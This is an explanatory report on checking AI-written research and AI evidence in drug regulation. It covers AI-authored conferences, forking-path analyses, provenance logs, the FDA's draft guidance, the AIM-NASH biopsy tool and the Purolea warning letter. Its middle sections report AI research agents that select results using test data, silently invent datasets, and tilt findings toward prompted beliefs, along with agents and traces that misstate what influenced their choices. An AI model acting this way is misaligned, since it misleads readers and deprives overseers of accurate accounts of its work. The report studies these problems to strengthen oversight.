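Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, required every paper to have an AI system as its main author. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, describe two compulsory checklists. One covered methods and ethics, and authors used the other to estimate how much of the work AI had done at each of four stages, from forming the hypothesis to writing the paper. The organizers rejected 62 of the 315 submissions as incomplete, and three AI models reviewed the other 253. Human experts then reviewed the 79 with the highest scores, and the organizers accepted 48.

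Checklists depend on authors answering truthfully, so the organizers also had software search the web for every reference. It found all the references for only 111 of the 253 papers (44%). A failed search raises doubts about a reference but doesn't prove that it is fake.

The AI reviewers' scores varied widely. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an average score of 4.23 out of 6, while GPT-5's average of 2.30 was much closer to the human experts' scores. Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", but the human reviewer suspected that the authors either hadn't finished the experiments or had reported only the positive results. With a log of every experiment, the reviewer could have checked which was true.

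The ICAIS 2025 conference also used AI reviewers but left the final decision to a human expert. According to *AiraXiv* (2026), it received 114 submissions, 82 of them AI-generated, and accepted 42.

The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI and several universities, chooses a question in machine learning, runs the experiments and writes the paper. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the researchers sent three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025 with the organizers' consent. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from AI, but not which ones. One of the three scored 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's average threshold for acceptance, and the other two fell short. The researchers withdrew all three, as they had decided in advance.

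The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, and the researchers thought none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. People had picked the most promising outputs at each stage, so the typical paper was probably worse. These results are old, but reviewers using the code and logs also found integrity problems in many of the newer FARS papers.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested how much such records help. They gave a later version of the AI Scientist and another system an invented task, sorting sequences of colored shapes by a hidden rule, so that neither could have seen the answer in training. Both systems tended to choose which experiments to report by looking at scores on the test data, which researchers are supposed to save for a final check. This inflates the result: if ten versions of a method are all 70% accurate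 but their test scores range from 66% to 74% by chance, the paper will report 74%. Both systems also sometimes made up their own datasets, or used only part of the data they received, without mentioning it in the paper.

Luo and colleagues then had an AI auditor check whether papers contained faults like these. It was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. The researchers recommend that journals require logs and code for AI-generated research. An auditor that is wrong a quarter of the time shouldn't reject papers by itself, but the experiment is good evidence that the paper alone isn't enough to detect these faults reliably.

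### The analyses that readers never see

People can be selective about AI results too. In a Kosmos run on Alzheimer's disease, the system wrote reports after 8 and 35 rounds. The team found the 8-round report more cohesive, rewrote its titles and summaries, and had Kosmos produce a final report from the rewritten text. They disclosed this, but readers couldn't have discovered it from the links between each statement and its code.

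An AI agent can make many more such choices in a few minutes. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents a dataset, a question and a short statement of belief, such as a view for or against immigration. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report. When the question was whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, agents with opposite beliefs got nearly the same results in the first round. By the end, the pro-immigration agents tended to report positive effects and the anti-immigration agents negative ones. A smaller gap appeared even when the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real effect.

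Reviewers couldn't see a problem in most of the reports. Across four questions, an AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 reports (86%), and a majority of human experts passed 31 of the 40 they read. Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) reports a milder result on a similar question. An anti-immigration prompt changed the agents' methods but not their average estimates. The weak point was the step from an estimate to a verdict, much as in the Kosmos audit. Miao's agents may have drifted further because each could choose from 100 models. Agents can also disagree without any prompt about beliefs. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), independent runs on the same data often reached opposite verdicts on the hypothesis.

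Miao and colleagues propose that papers report an m-value, the probability that another plausible analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. Suppose independent agents analyze the data on treatment X in 100 ways and only three find a drop of 12% or more. The m-value is then about 0.03, so readers know that the reported 12% drop was an unusual result. The 100 analyses would cost $168, at $1.68 each.

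A different check is to rerun the agent that wrote the paper. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, asked four frontier agents for a compelling finding from simulated data with no real effects. A result counts as significant if its p-value, the probability of a result at least that strong when there is no effect, is 0.05 or less. A valid test chosen in advance would produce a significant result 5% of the time. The agents reported one 54% to 98% of the time.

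To correct for this, the researchers reset the agent and rerun it many times on random parts of the data. They count how often it chooses the same analysis overall, and how often it does so when that analysis looks good. If the agent is twice as likely to choose the analysis in those cases than it is overall, they double the p-value, so 0.03 becomes 0.06 and is no longer significant. In simulations, this brought the rate of false findings back to near 5%.

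Letting editors rerun the agent is a better reason for keeping provenance records than most of those in disclosure rules. An editor needs the exact model, prompt and tools, and can rerun the agent only while the company still offers that model. The method also works only if nobody changed the prompt after seeing the results, because that person's choices would add another layer of selection that an editor can't rerun.

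### What a reasoning trace can show

Reading the model's reasoning trace would be a simpler check for an editor, and traces do sometimes show how the model chose its analysis. In Miao's experiment, two agents got essentially the same small negative estimate. The anti-immigration agent treated it as a finding, while the pro-immigration agent wrote that differences between countries had probably distorted it and added more controls. Both responses are defensible, so an editor who saw only one of the traces might have noticed nothing wrong.

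Traces also leave things out. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that gave away the answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so the trace should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Both models are old now, so these rates may not apply to current ones.

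Gunsilius and colleagues found a related problem in 2026 by comparing agents' statements with their choices, though they didn't measure how complete the traces were. OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its own search for results, but it was still 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis again when the result was significant. Other agents also claimed not to select results when they did. The agents weren't necessarily lying, since a model may have no accurate way to report what influenced it.

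A derivation doesn't have this weakness, because Lean checks the proof itself, not the model's account of it. But a derivation doesn't record what the model did before arriving at it. A trace may show that the model tested three other markers before settling on Y, or dropped some patients after seeing their results. Either would give an editor good reason to doubt the 12%, but the editor learns very little from a trace that shows neither.

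A log of what the agent did is more useful than its reasoning trace for finding discarded analyses, because the software that runs the agent's code can record every command, whether or not the command appears in the trace. If a journal can ask for only one of the two, it should ask for the log.

### Proposals for machine-readable records

Three proposals from 2026 would make such records a standard part of a paper. Ma proposes that authors submit a map of their argument, called a blueprint. In *Inspectable AI for Science*, Binkyte, Abuaddba and colleagues (2026) propose treating the use of AI as a research object, a package that researchers can inspect and cite like a dataset. In *AI-augmented science and the new institutional scarcities*, Lovén (2026) calls for a provenance record with every paper that used AI.

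| Proposal | What it stores | Who would keep it | Use so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ma's blueprint | Claims, evidence, assumptions, definitions, open questions and objections, with links that show how they relate | No archive named; Ma's own example is on GitHub | A prototype |
| Binkyte and colleagues' research object | Model, settings, prompts, outputs and human edits | Authors submit it with the paper; the journal decides who sees which parts | One demonstration, on a literature review |
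| Lovén's provenance record | Model version, data sources, prompts, human decisions and a log connecting them | arXiv, OpenReview or a new community archive | None |

None of the three papers reports that a journal has adopted its proposal. Lovén says arXiv and OpenReview, a site that many conferences use for peer review, lack the money or staff to store the records, verify signatures and settle disputes. arXiv is already struggling to handle its submissions, so it is unlikely to volunteer for this work.

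The repository for *Universal distance modes from DESI BAO and Type Ia supernovae* (2026), a cosmology paper, lists each scientific claim with the figures, numbers and code that support it and the other claims it depends on. If one result is wrong, a reader can look up which claims depend on it.

AI systems could do much of the clerical work of tracing claims to evidence. ScientistOne tags claims with their evidence while it drafts but removes the tags from the final paper. A journal that wanted the tags would only have to ask authors to leave them in. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes a system that connects ideas from the literature to code and keeps a list of repairs and unresolved problems.

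A map of the argument helps least with interpretation. Ma's blueprint has a box for conclusions that depend on several premises together, and Kosmos's claim about brain membranes would go in one. Ma warns that authors can hide a weak argument in such a box. The software can flag a suspicious box, but a reviewer has to judge whether the conclusion follows. The reviewer can attach an objection to that exact claim in the blueprint, and the author then has to answer it.

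Authors could also alter a log before submitting it. To detect edits, Binkyte and colleagues use hashes, which are short codes computed from a file. If anyone edits the file, its hash changes. But a hash only shows that a log hasn't changed since the hash was recorded, so an author could edit the log first, compute the hash afterwards, and still pass the check. A journal would need the AI company or computing platform to record the hash at the time of the run. Full logs may also contain patients' data or unpublished ideas. Under Binkyte's scheme, reviewers might see only a summary and the hashes, while a trusted auditor sees the logs with sensitive parts removed.

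### A complete log of invented data

A provenance record usually begins when the data enter the AI system, so it can be complete and accurate even if the data are made up. Suppose no patient has ever taken treatment X, but someone types invented blood tests for 200 patients into a spreadsheet and asks an honest AI system whether the treatment lowers marker Y. The code runs and finds a 12% reduction, every claim can be traced to a file, and the hashes match. Other agents run 100 analyses of the same data and mostly agree.

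Logs can reveal data that the AI system itself made up. When the systems that Luo and colleagues tested made up datasets, the code that generated them could be found, even though the papers didn't mention it. But if the data were false before the system received them, someone has to check the laboratory's records of the blood tests. A drug regulator can inspect those records, but a journal usually can't.

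## The FDA's draft guidance on AI-produced evidence, and the AIM-NASH biopsy tool

Drug regulators have an advantage over journals even before they inspect a laboratory, because in a major clinical trial the FDA's reviewers can usually follow most of the steps from the patients' measurements to the claim that a drug works. When an AI model produces some of those measurements, for example by scoring a biopsy, the reviewers may not be able to follow how it reached them. In January 2025 the FDA proposed a way to judge such models by how well they perform.

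### What the FDA expects of ordinary statistics

The sponsor names the main outcome in the trial protocol, and fixes a detailed analysis plan before the people running the trial learn which patients received the drug. In the earlier example of treatment X and marker Y, the plan would specify which week to compare and how to handle patients who stopped taking X. A sponsor who measured 20 markers couldn't present whichever one looked best by chance as the main result, because the FDA would already know which one the sponsor had named.

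For trials that began after December 17, 2016, the FDA requires data in standard formats. One set of files records what the trial collected about each patient. A second set, built from the first, contains the variables ready for analysis. The sponsor also supplies the programs that built the second set and produced the main results, so a reviewer can see how the analysis handled patients who dropped out. The American Journal of Political Science asks only for the variables an author used, while the FDA also gets the rest of the trial's data.

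These rules work equally well if an AI system wrote the analysis programs, since a reviewer can check a program without trusting its author. They work less well for a neural network that scores liver biopsy images. A reviewer can run the network again and get the same score, but that is no reason to believe the score is correct.

### The seven steps

The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is a draft set of recommendations for sponsors whose AI models produce information or data about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It has seven steps:

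1. State the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, including any other evidence that will help to answer the question.
3. Assess the risk.
4. Plan how to establish the model's credibility.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is good enough for this use.

The risk in step 3 depends on model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is how much the model's output counts relative to the other evidence. Decision consequence is how severe and how likely the harm from a wrong decision would be. The same model can therefore be high-risk in one trial and low-risk in another. The FDA illustrates the first three steps with two invented drugs.

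| | Drug A | Drug B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question | Which trial participants can safely go home after a dose? | Does each vial contain the right volume? |
| What the model does | Predicts a dangerous reaction from lab values and other characteristics | Checks images of every vial |
| Other evidence | None | Staff measure a sample from each batch |
| Influence | High | Low |
| Consequence | High | High |
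| Risk | High | Medium |

Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials everyone stayed in the hospital for 24 hours after a dose. Those trials showed that some people were at low risk, and the sponsor wants to use a model to identify them. The model's output alone determines who goes home. If it wrongly rates someone as low risk, that person may have the reaction far from proper treatment.

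If 1,000 people take Drug A and 20 of them have the reaction, a model that sends everybody home is right about 980 people, or 98%, but identifies none of the 20. A sponsor therefore has to report a more informative measure than overall accuracy, such as sensitivity, the share of people with the reaction whom the model flagged in advance. The FDA also wants a confidence interval with every estimate. If the test data included 50 people who had the reaction and the model flagged all 50, it could still plausibly miss up to 6% of such people in future. At a 2% reaction rate, finding 50 such people would take about 2,500 participants, more than many drugs have had at that stage of testing.

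If the evidence isn't good enough, in step 7 the sponsor can collect more data, test the model more rigorously, add safeguards, change the type of model, or give up on the proposed use. It can also reduce the model's influence. For Drug A, a doctor might have to confirm each low-risk rating with a separate blood test, so the model would no longer decide alone.

The measurements on Drug B's vials reduce the model's influence in the same way, but they catch widespread faults better than rare ones. If the filling machine underfills a whole batch, any sample will reveal it. But if only 10 vials in a batch of 10,000 are underfilled and staff measure 20, the chance that they measure even one of the 10 is about 2%, so the camera is effectively the only check on rare faults. A factory without the camera would miss them too, which is perhaps why a medium rating is still reasonable.

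### What a high-risk sponsor may have to document

The FDA may ask for very little documentation for some low-risk models, but for a high-risk model like Drug A's it may ask for everything in this table and more.

| Subject | What the sponsor may have to describe |
| --- | --- |
| The model | Inputs, outputs, architecture and parameters; how the developer chose the features; why this type of model suits the task |
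| Development data | How the developer collected, labeled, processed and divided the data; why they are accurate, complete, traceable and representative |
| Training | The learning method and settings; performance with confidence intervals; measures against overfitting; any pre-trained model and the data behind it; software quality control |
| Testing | How the test data stayed separate; how well predictions matched them; whether they resemble the cases the model will meet; uncertainty, limitations, possible biases and checks on the code |

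It is important to keep test data separate from development data, which the AI research systems in Luo and colleagues' experiment failed to do. Under the draft, a sponsor would explain how it kept the two apart, perhaps by testing the model on a different clinical trial, and would have to justify any overlap. If a person will work with the model, the sponsor should test them together, since the person may correct the model's mistakes or accept them too readily.

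The FDA strongly encourages sponsors to discuss the risk and the plan before they start the work, so the sponsor of Drug A could learn that it needs more test data while it can still collect them. Journals rarely offer anything similar, and an economist usually learns that a package is inadequate after finishing the paper.

Depending on what the FDA and the sponsor agree, the sponsor may submit the final report as part of an application or keep it on file until the FDA asks for it, for instance during an inspection. Keeping it on file saves reviewers' time, but a sponsor that expects nobody to read its report may write a worse one.

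### What the draft leaves out

The draft doesn't cover AI in drug discovery. If a model suggests a molecule, the sponsor still has to test it in the laboratory, in animals and in people, and those tests don't depend on why the model suggested it. Cole's factors could similarly be checked without knowing how he found them, although that took one multiplication and testing a molecule takes years.

The FDA also excludes AI used to make work more efficient, such as drafting a regulatory submission, as long as it doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study's results. That condition matters. An AI system that improves the grammar of a trial report is clearly outside the draft. One that summarizes 300 reports of side effects could leave out the three most serious, and then the exclusion might no longer apply. The FDA gives no example of where the line falls and advises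 sponsors who are unsure to ask. (AI-written manufacturing records have already led to an FDA warning letter, to a company called Purolea.)

An AI-generated submission could therefore fall almost entirely outside the draft guidance if AI wrote the text but people produced and checked the results. There is some sense in this, because the sponsor is responsible for the document and reviewers can compare its claims with the patients' data. But reviewers can't act on an omission unless they notice it, and the errors that every AI reviewer missed in Litvak's test were omissions.

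For models the draft covers, the FDA asks for evidence about how the developer built the model and how well it performs, but not for a derivation of each output. The sponsor of Drug A wouldn't have to explain why the model sent one participant home. The FDA acknowledges that it can be hard to understand how a model reaches its conclusions, but it responds by asking for a detailed account of the methods used to develop the model.

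A simpler model could sometimes provide both. If Drug A's model added two points for age over 65 and three for a high liver enzyme, a doctor could recompute any participant's score and question it. The sponsor has to explain its choice of model, so reviewers can ask whether a scoring rule like this would do nearly as well. A simple rule is unlikely to come close to a complex model's performance on images.

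### How AIM-NASH scores a biopsy

The best-documented case of a regulator accepting measured performance is a tool called AIM-NASH, from the Boston company PathAI. It scores liver biopsies in trials of drugs for MASH, a disease in which fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. (Doctors used to call the disease NASH, and PathAI (2025) has since renamed the tool AIM-MASH.)

Pathologists, the doctors who examine tissue, score four features of each biopsy. Fat and inflammation each get 0 to 3 points, ballooning (swollen liver cells) gets 0 to 2, and scarring gets 0 to 4. Trials use these scores to decide who can enroll and whether a drug worked. A typical trial requires at least four points across fat, inflammation and ballooning, with at least one point for each. A patient can therefore be kept out of the trial because one pathologist sees no ballooning where another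 sees a little.

Such disagreements are common. The European Medicines Agency (EMA)'s *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) measures agreement with a statistic called weighted kappa:

kappa = 1 − (average disagreement) / (average disagreement expected by chance)

A two-point disagreement counts twice as much as a one-point disagreement. If two readers differ by 0.3 points on average and would differ by 0.9 if someone shuffled their scores, kappa is 1 − 0.3/0.9, or 0.67. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In one study that the EMA cites, pathologists scored the same slides twice, and the kappa between their first and second inflammation scores was only 0.227. Another study found 0.60.

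Because of this noise, trials need more patients. Suppose 20% of patients on a placebo and 40% on the drug truly improve. If readers misclassify one patient in five, the trial will show improvement in 32% and 44%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 12. The sponsor then needs about 250 patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If readers misclassify only one in ten, the sponsor needs about 135 per group. More consistent scoring could save a sponsor a lot of money and spare many patients a biopsy.

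AIM-NASH works in two stages. First, neural networks label each pixel in a scan of the biopsy as fat, inflammation, scar tissue or another feature. PathAI trained these networks on 116,346 annotations by 76 pathologists. Then other networks, trained on scores from ten expert pathologists, use the labeled scan to score the biopsy. During training, this second stage also estimates whether each expert tends to score high or low, and it removes that tendency from the final score.

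The pathologist can display the map over the biopsy and see which areas the tool counted as scar tissue. This is a limited form of checkable reasoning. The map can reveal an obvious mistake, such as a fold in the tissue labeled as a scar, but it doesn't show why the tool scored a given pattern of scars as a 3 instead of a 2.

### The evidence behind the two decisions

The EMA's committee adopted its opinion in February 2025, about 20 months after PathAI applied. The FDA (2025) followed on December 8, making AIM-NASH the first AI tool to qualify under its program for drug development tools. Qualification means that a regulator has accepted a tool for a stated purpose, so each sponsor doesn't have to prove its value again. If validation cost $5 million and 20 trials used the tool, the cost would be $250,000 per trial. (Both numbers are invented.)

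PathAI first tested the tool on 632 cases from a trial that wasn't used in training. The tool met the usual standard, but the EMA notes that PathAI hadn't documented its acceptance criteria beforehand. PathAI did document them before the second test, which used 250 cases it selected from trials by Gilead and Novo Nordisk. Three pathologists scored the cases. The tool would pass if the lower end of its confidence interval was no more than 0.1 below the pathologists' average agreement with each other.

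| Feature | Usable slides | Tool's agreement with the consensus (95% interval) | Pathologists' agreement with each other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fat | 231 | 0.68 (0.62–0.75) | 0.55 |
| Inflammation | 231 | 0.50 (0.42–0.58) | 0.45 |
| Ballooning | 231 | 0.49 (0.41–0.56) | 0.39 |
| Scarring | 220 | 0.70 (0.65–0.74) | 0.65 |

The tool passed easily, but the comparison favored it. A consensus of three people varies less than one person's score, so almost any reasonable reader would agree more closely with the consensus than with another individual.

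The final validation was fairer because it compared pathologists' scores, with and without the tool, against the same expert consensus. According to the EMA, the assisted scores were at least as accurate for fat and scarring, within a margin set in advance, and more accurate for inflammation and ballooning, the two features on which pathologists disagree most. *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Quality Assurance*, a review of AI in medicine, reports that this work involved more than 1,400 biopsies from four trials and 13,000 readings.

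The EMA's announcement says that one pathologist using AIM-NASH can determine disease activity with less variability than the current standard, a consensus of three pathologists. The FDA says only that assisted readings agreed with expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists' readings did. The FDA's description is the safer summary of accuracy, because a study that treats the consensus as the correct answer can't show that the tool is more accurate than the consensus. Such a study can still show that the tool is more consistent.

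AIM-NASH's main strength is its consistency. Its developers report in *AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials* that it gave the same scores when it read the same images again, a kappa of 1. Its kappa with the expert consensus was between 0.62 and 0.74. The agreement with experts is more important, because a tool that repeated the same mistake every time would also have a kappa of 1 with itself.

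### Who makes the final decision

The FDA and the EMA both require a human reader. The FDA says pathologists are fully responsible for the final interpretation and must review the image and the tool's scores before accepting or rejecting the scores. The EMA describes the tool as a supplement to a single central pathologist.

In the workflow the EMA reviewed, the pathologist first checks that the sample is usable and looks for signs of other diseases. If the pathologist's own view is within one point of the tool's score for each feature, the tool's scores stand. If the pathologist and the tool differ by two points, the case goes to a second pathologist. If the two pathologists can't agree, the first pathologist's scores are final.

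A one-point difference matters on these scales because many MASH trials count a one-point drop in scarring as a success. If the tool scores a patient's scarring as 3 before treatment and 2 afterward, and the pathologist would have given 3 both times, the patient counts as improved and nobody has to review the disagreement. PathAI's rule is meant to reduce individual bias, and letting pathologists overrule every one-point difference would bring back the noise that the tool is supposed to remove. But under the rule, the pathologist mainly guards against large errors, and the trial relies on the tool's measured performance for small ones.

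The EMA reports that pathologists have so far rejected a negligible number of scores. The tool may rarely be two points off, or pathologists may be reluctant to disagree with a score they have already seen. A sponsor could distinguish between these explanations by having pathologists score some slides before seeing the tool's answer, or by occasionally showing them a deliberately wrong score.

### Why performance can be enough here

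AIM-NASH is a good candidate for this kind of evidence, mainly because the scoring by pathologists that it replaces has no derivation either. A pathologist who scores ballooning as 1 is making a trained judgment and can say little more than that some of the cells look swollen. Requiring a proof from the tool would hold it to a standard that pathologists don't meet.

The task is also narrow and repetitive. Thousands of slides already have expert scores, so PathAI could measure how often the tool agrees with experts on cases much like those it will score. An AI-written paper about a new question has no such set of test cases. An editor who knows that a system's last 100 papers were 80% accurate has some idea how accurate the next one will be, but doesn't know which of its claims are wrong.

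A trial can also tolerate occasional mistakes, whereas one false step can ruin a whole proof. If the tool misreads 5% of biopsies at random, the errors fall on both the drug and placebo groups and mainly make a real benefit look slightly smaller. The tool is given only images, with no information about who took the drug, so its errors are unlikely to favor the drug unless the drug changes how the tissue looks in some misleading way.

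When researchers used the tool to rescore finished trials, they sometimes found statistically significant benefits that the original pathologists' scores had not shown, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Quality Assurance*. Sponsors would welcome such results, which is a reason for suspicion. But less noisy scoring should reveal some real effects, and the EMA concluded that rescoring made the results clearer without introducing bias.

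### Changed populations, shared errors and drift

All the validation data for AIM-NASH came from the United States, so the tool may perform worse elsewhere, and the EMA recommended including pathologists from other regions in any further validation. The qualification also covers only one model of slide scanner, the Aperio AT2. PathAI tested whether pathologists read scans from that machine as well as glass slides. Across 159 cases, their agreement with a reference diagnosis was 0.743 on screen and 0.745 on glass. That difference is negligible, but it could be larger with another scanner.

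Some scores were rare even in the American data. PathAI's second test included only ten cases with no inflammation and two with the highest grade. A tool that misread half of all highest-grade slides would still have a one-in-four chance of reading both correctly. PathAI gave rare grades extra weight in training and plans to collect more examples as sponsors use the tool. A trial that enrolls many patients with these grades should probably check the tool's scores for them separately.

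Errors that experts share are harder to detect. Experts both trained and graded the tool, so if they all misjudge a certain pattern, the tool will learn the mistake and the test will count it as correct. PathAI's adjustment for individual pathologists removes one expert's tendency to score high, but not a tendency common to all ten. If every trial uses AIM-NASH, every trial could also have the same error, whereas the quirks of different pathologists reading different trials partly cancel out across the field.

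The best response to this objection is evidence that doesn't depend on pathologists' opinions. The developers found that a finer-grained version of the tool's scores predicted how long patients with advanced scarring went before their disease progressed. The evidence was stronger for stage 3 patients (p < 0.0001) than for stage 4 patients (p = 0.03). The tool evidently measures something real about the disease, although neither this result nor agreement with experts can prove that each of the cruder scores used in trials is right.

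The third worry is drift, a decline in performance as conditions change. AIM-NASH is locked, meaning it doesn't keep learning from new slides, and the qualification applies only to the locked version. But the slides can still change if a laboratory switches to a new stain, or if new drugs produce livers that look different from those in the training data. PathAI plans to monitor changes in the patient population and in how often the tool and pathologists disagree, and to report the results when a sponsor uses the tool in an application.

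Locking a tool creates a problem because software needs repairs. PathAI changed the tool during the second test, judged the change to be low-risk and didn't repeat the test. It also classified three later updates as low-risk, and the EMA agreed. The EMA has no procedure for approving changes to a qualified tool, so each sponsor has to document even minor changes in its application, and a major change may require a new qualification. The FDA has a similar gap. Henderson explains in *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* that medical device makers can get advance approval for a plan of future updates to an AI model, but no equivalent exists for AI used in drug development.

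Drift is probably a greater concern for Drug B's camera than for a trial, because a trial ends after a few years and a factory may use the same camera for a decade. In that time, suppliers may change the glass and technicians may replace the lamps. The FDA therefore recommends that manufacturers monitor performance continually, state in advance what would trigger a new test, and report changes that affect the model's performance.

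### Still a draft

The guidance appears to have still been a draft in December 2026, nearly two years after the FDA published it. Henderson notes that the comment period closed in April 2025. Even a final version wouldn't be binding, since FDA guidance only makes recommendations and sponsors can use another approach that satisfies the law. But these recommendations have more force than many journals' rules, because a sponsor who ignores them risks a delay, and the FDA can refuse to approve a drug if it doesn't trust the evidence.

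The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* says that its drug center drew on experience with more than 500 submissions with AI components from 2016 to 2023, and on over 800 comments on an earlier discussion paper, for the draft guidance. In January 2026 the FDA and the EMA published ten joint principles of good AI practice in drug development, which, like the draft guidance, aren't binding. Henderson finds them close in spirit to principles that regulators wrote for medical devices in 2021, which call for representative data, expertise from several fields and continued monitoring. The joint principles are useful mainly because a sponsor usually wants to sell a drug in both markets and would rather not validate the same model twice under different rules.

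Eglovitch (2026), in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*, reports that in July the FDA's drug center updated its plans for the year to include guidance on testing AI-based software in manufacturing and clinical investigations. The center doesn't have to follow those plans.

Changes in leadership have made the timing harder to predict. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, left in May 2026, and Axios' *Makary's exit creates new uncertainty at FDA* (2026) reported that Kyle Diamantas, who had run the agency's food center, would lead it temporarily. By July the chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer had left too, according to PharmaVoice. Tala Fakhouri was a contact for the draft at the FDA and now works for Parexel, which runs trials for sponsors. She told PharmaVoice that the departures mainly affect the agency's own use of AI,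 and that the policy on sponsors' use hadn't changed and she didn't expect it to. She also said that even the fastest guidance would take about a year, which is "very slow" for AI.

Under an executive order from September 2026, new FDA pages use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". But the FDA (2026) says that existing guidance remains in effect as written and that the order creates no new requirements for sponsors.

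### What it costs sponsors

Nobody seems to have published a reliable estimate of what the seven steps would cost. In pharmaphorum's *Regulating the invisible hand*, published a month after the draft, Nikhil Pradhan, a lawyer at Foley & Lardner, said the extra information would be no more onerous than what companies already provide for methods without AI. Vivek Ahuja of EVERSANA, which provides services to drug companies, expected some initial technology costs. Both work for firms that advise the industry, and a small company with one drug might have been more concerned about the burden.

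The earlier formula gives a rough estimate of when the documentation is worth its cost. Suppose the documentation and the FDA's review of it together cost $300,000, 5% of models have a serious fault, and the process raises the chance of catching one by 30 percentage points. The requirement is then worthwhile if an undetected fault would cost more than $20 million. A fault that made the main outcome of a large trial unreliable could easily cost that much, even before counting harm to patients. A fault in a model that only helps staff schedule appointments could not, which supports the FDA's decision to match the paperwork to the risk.

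Pradhan was more concerned about trade secrets. A company that once treated its model as a black box might now have to describe it to the FDA, so he suggested it might need to spend more on patents. The risk is probably smaller than it sounds, because the law forbids the FDA from disclosing sponsors' trade secrets. A journal that wanted the same information would usually have to publish it or find referees willing to keep it secret, and some of those referees would work for competitors.

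## AI-written manufacturing records: an FDA warning letter and the EU's draft Annex 22

The FDA's draft guidance on AI models isn't binding, but the agency's rules for drug factories are. In April 2026 the FDA applied those rules to a company that had let AI agents write its production documents. European regulators have proposed a stricter rule that would keep that kind of AI out of the most important factory decisions.

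### The Purolea letter

Purolea Cosmetics Lab of Livonia, Michigan, made homeopathic drugs, including one for shingles and one for genital herpes. FDA investigators inspected its factory from October 28 to 30, 2025, and the agency sent a warning letter on April 2, 2026. According to the letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the company said it used AI agents to help comply with FDA rules. The agents had written its product specifications (the limits each product must meet), its procedures, and its master production records (the instructions for making each batch). The company's quality unit, the staff who approve documents and release products, had not adequately reviewed these documents.

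The investigators also found that Purolea had sold its drugs without process validation, the testing of whether a manufacturing process reliably produces what it should. The company replied that it hadn't known validation was required because its AI agent had never mentioned it.

Purolea had many other problems. The investigators saw insects, filth and leaves inside the building, and a loading door that opened directly from the production area to the outdoors. The company released products without testing them for microbes and relied on suppliers' test certificates without establishing that the certificates were reliable. It also failed to test properly for a contaminant that has caused fatal poisonings elsewhere. These problems make it impossible to tell how much harm the AI did, and the FDA doesn't identify any errors in the documents the AI wrote. Given its other failures, the company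 might well have skipped validation even without AI.

Purolea stopped making drugs and promised to stop distributing them. Some of its products were still on the market, so the FDA asked how the company would verify that they met their specifications. If Purolea resumes production, it must notify the agency first, and an authorized person in its quality unit must review and clear anything an AI agent produces for manufacturing. According to Manufacturing Chemist, the letter is believed to be the first FDA enforcement action to name AI misuse as a manufacturing violation. Eglovitch (2026) quotes an attorney who thinks the FDA isn't against AI in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*. The terms for Purolea fit that view because they allow the company to use AI with human review.

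### Why the FDA didn't need a new rule

The FDA relied on two general manufacturing rules. Under 21 CFR 211.22, the quality unit must review documents such as specifications and procedures, and check batch records before releasing a product. Under 21 CFR 211.100, a company must have adequate controls on its production process, and must validate that process before distributing the drug.

Neither duty depends on who wrote the documents. If Purolea had bought its procedures from a consultant, its quality unit would still have had to review them. Similarly, the FDA holds a drug's owner responsible for quality when a contract factory makes the drug, regardless of the agreement between them.

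Review and validation catch different errors. Suppose an AI agent writes that workers should mix a cream for 5 minutes, but the active ingredient needs 20 minutes to spread evenly. A reviewer could easily miss this, because 5 minutes looks reasonable. During validation, staff would take samples from the top, middle and bottom of the tank. If the samples had 80%, 100% and 120% of the intended strength, the company would know the procedure was wrong without examining the AI's reasoning.

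The only AI failure the FDA describes was an omission, and careful reading might not have caught it. Every sentence in a set of procedures can be correct even if the procedures leave out validation. To notice the gap, a reviewer has to compare the documents with a list of legal requirements from a source other than the AI.

### What a signature proves

A signature shows that someone approved a document, but it's weak evidence that they checked it, because an inspector sees the same signature whether the reviewer spent two days or four minutes on 60 pages.

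Even a careful reviewer can miss errors that are visible only across many documents. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool rated the risk of deviations (departures from normal factory procedure). Each rating looked plausible, and the quality team approved it. Bhandari and the client later compared several months of ratings and found that one site's deviations were always rated medium or low risk. The tool had learned from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. The tool gave lower ratings when words like "sterile" were missing, even to some deviations that should have been rated high risk.

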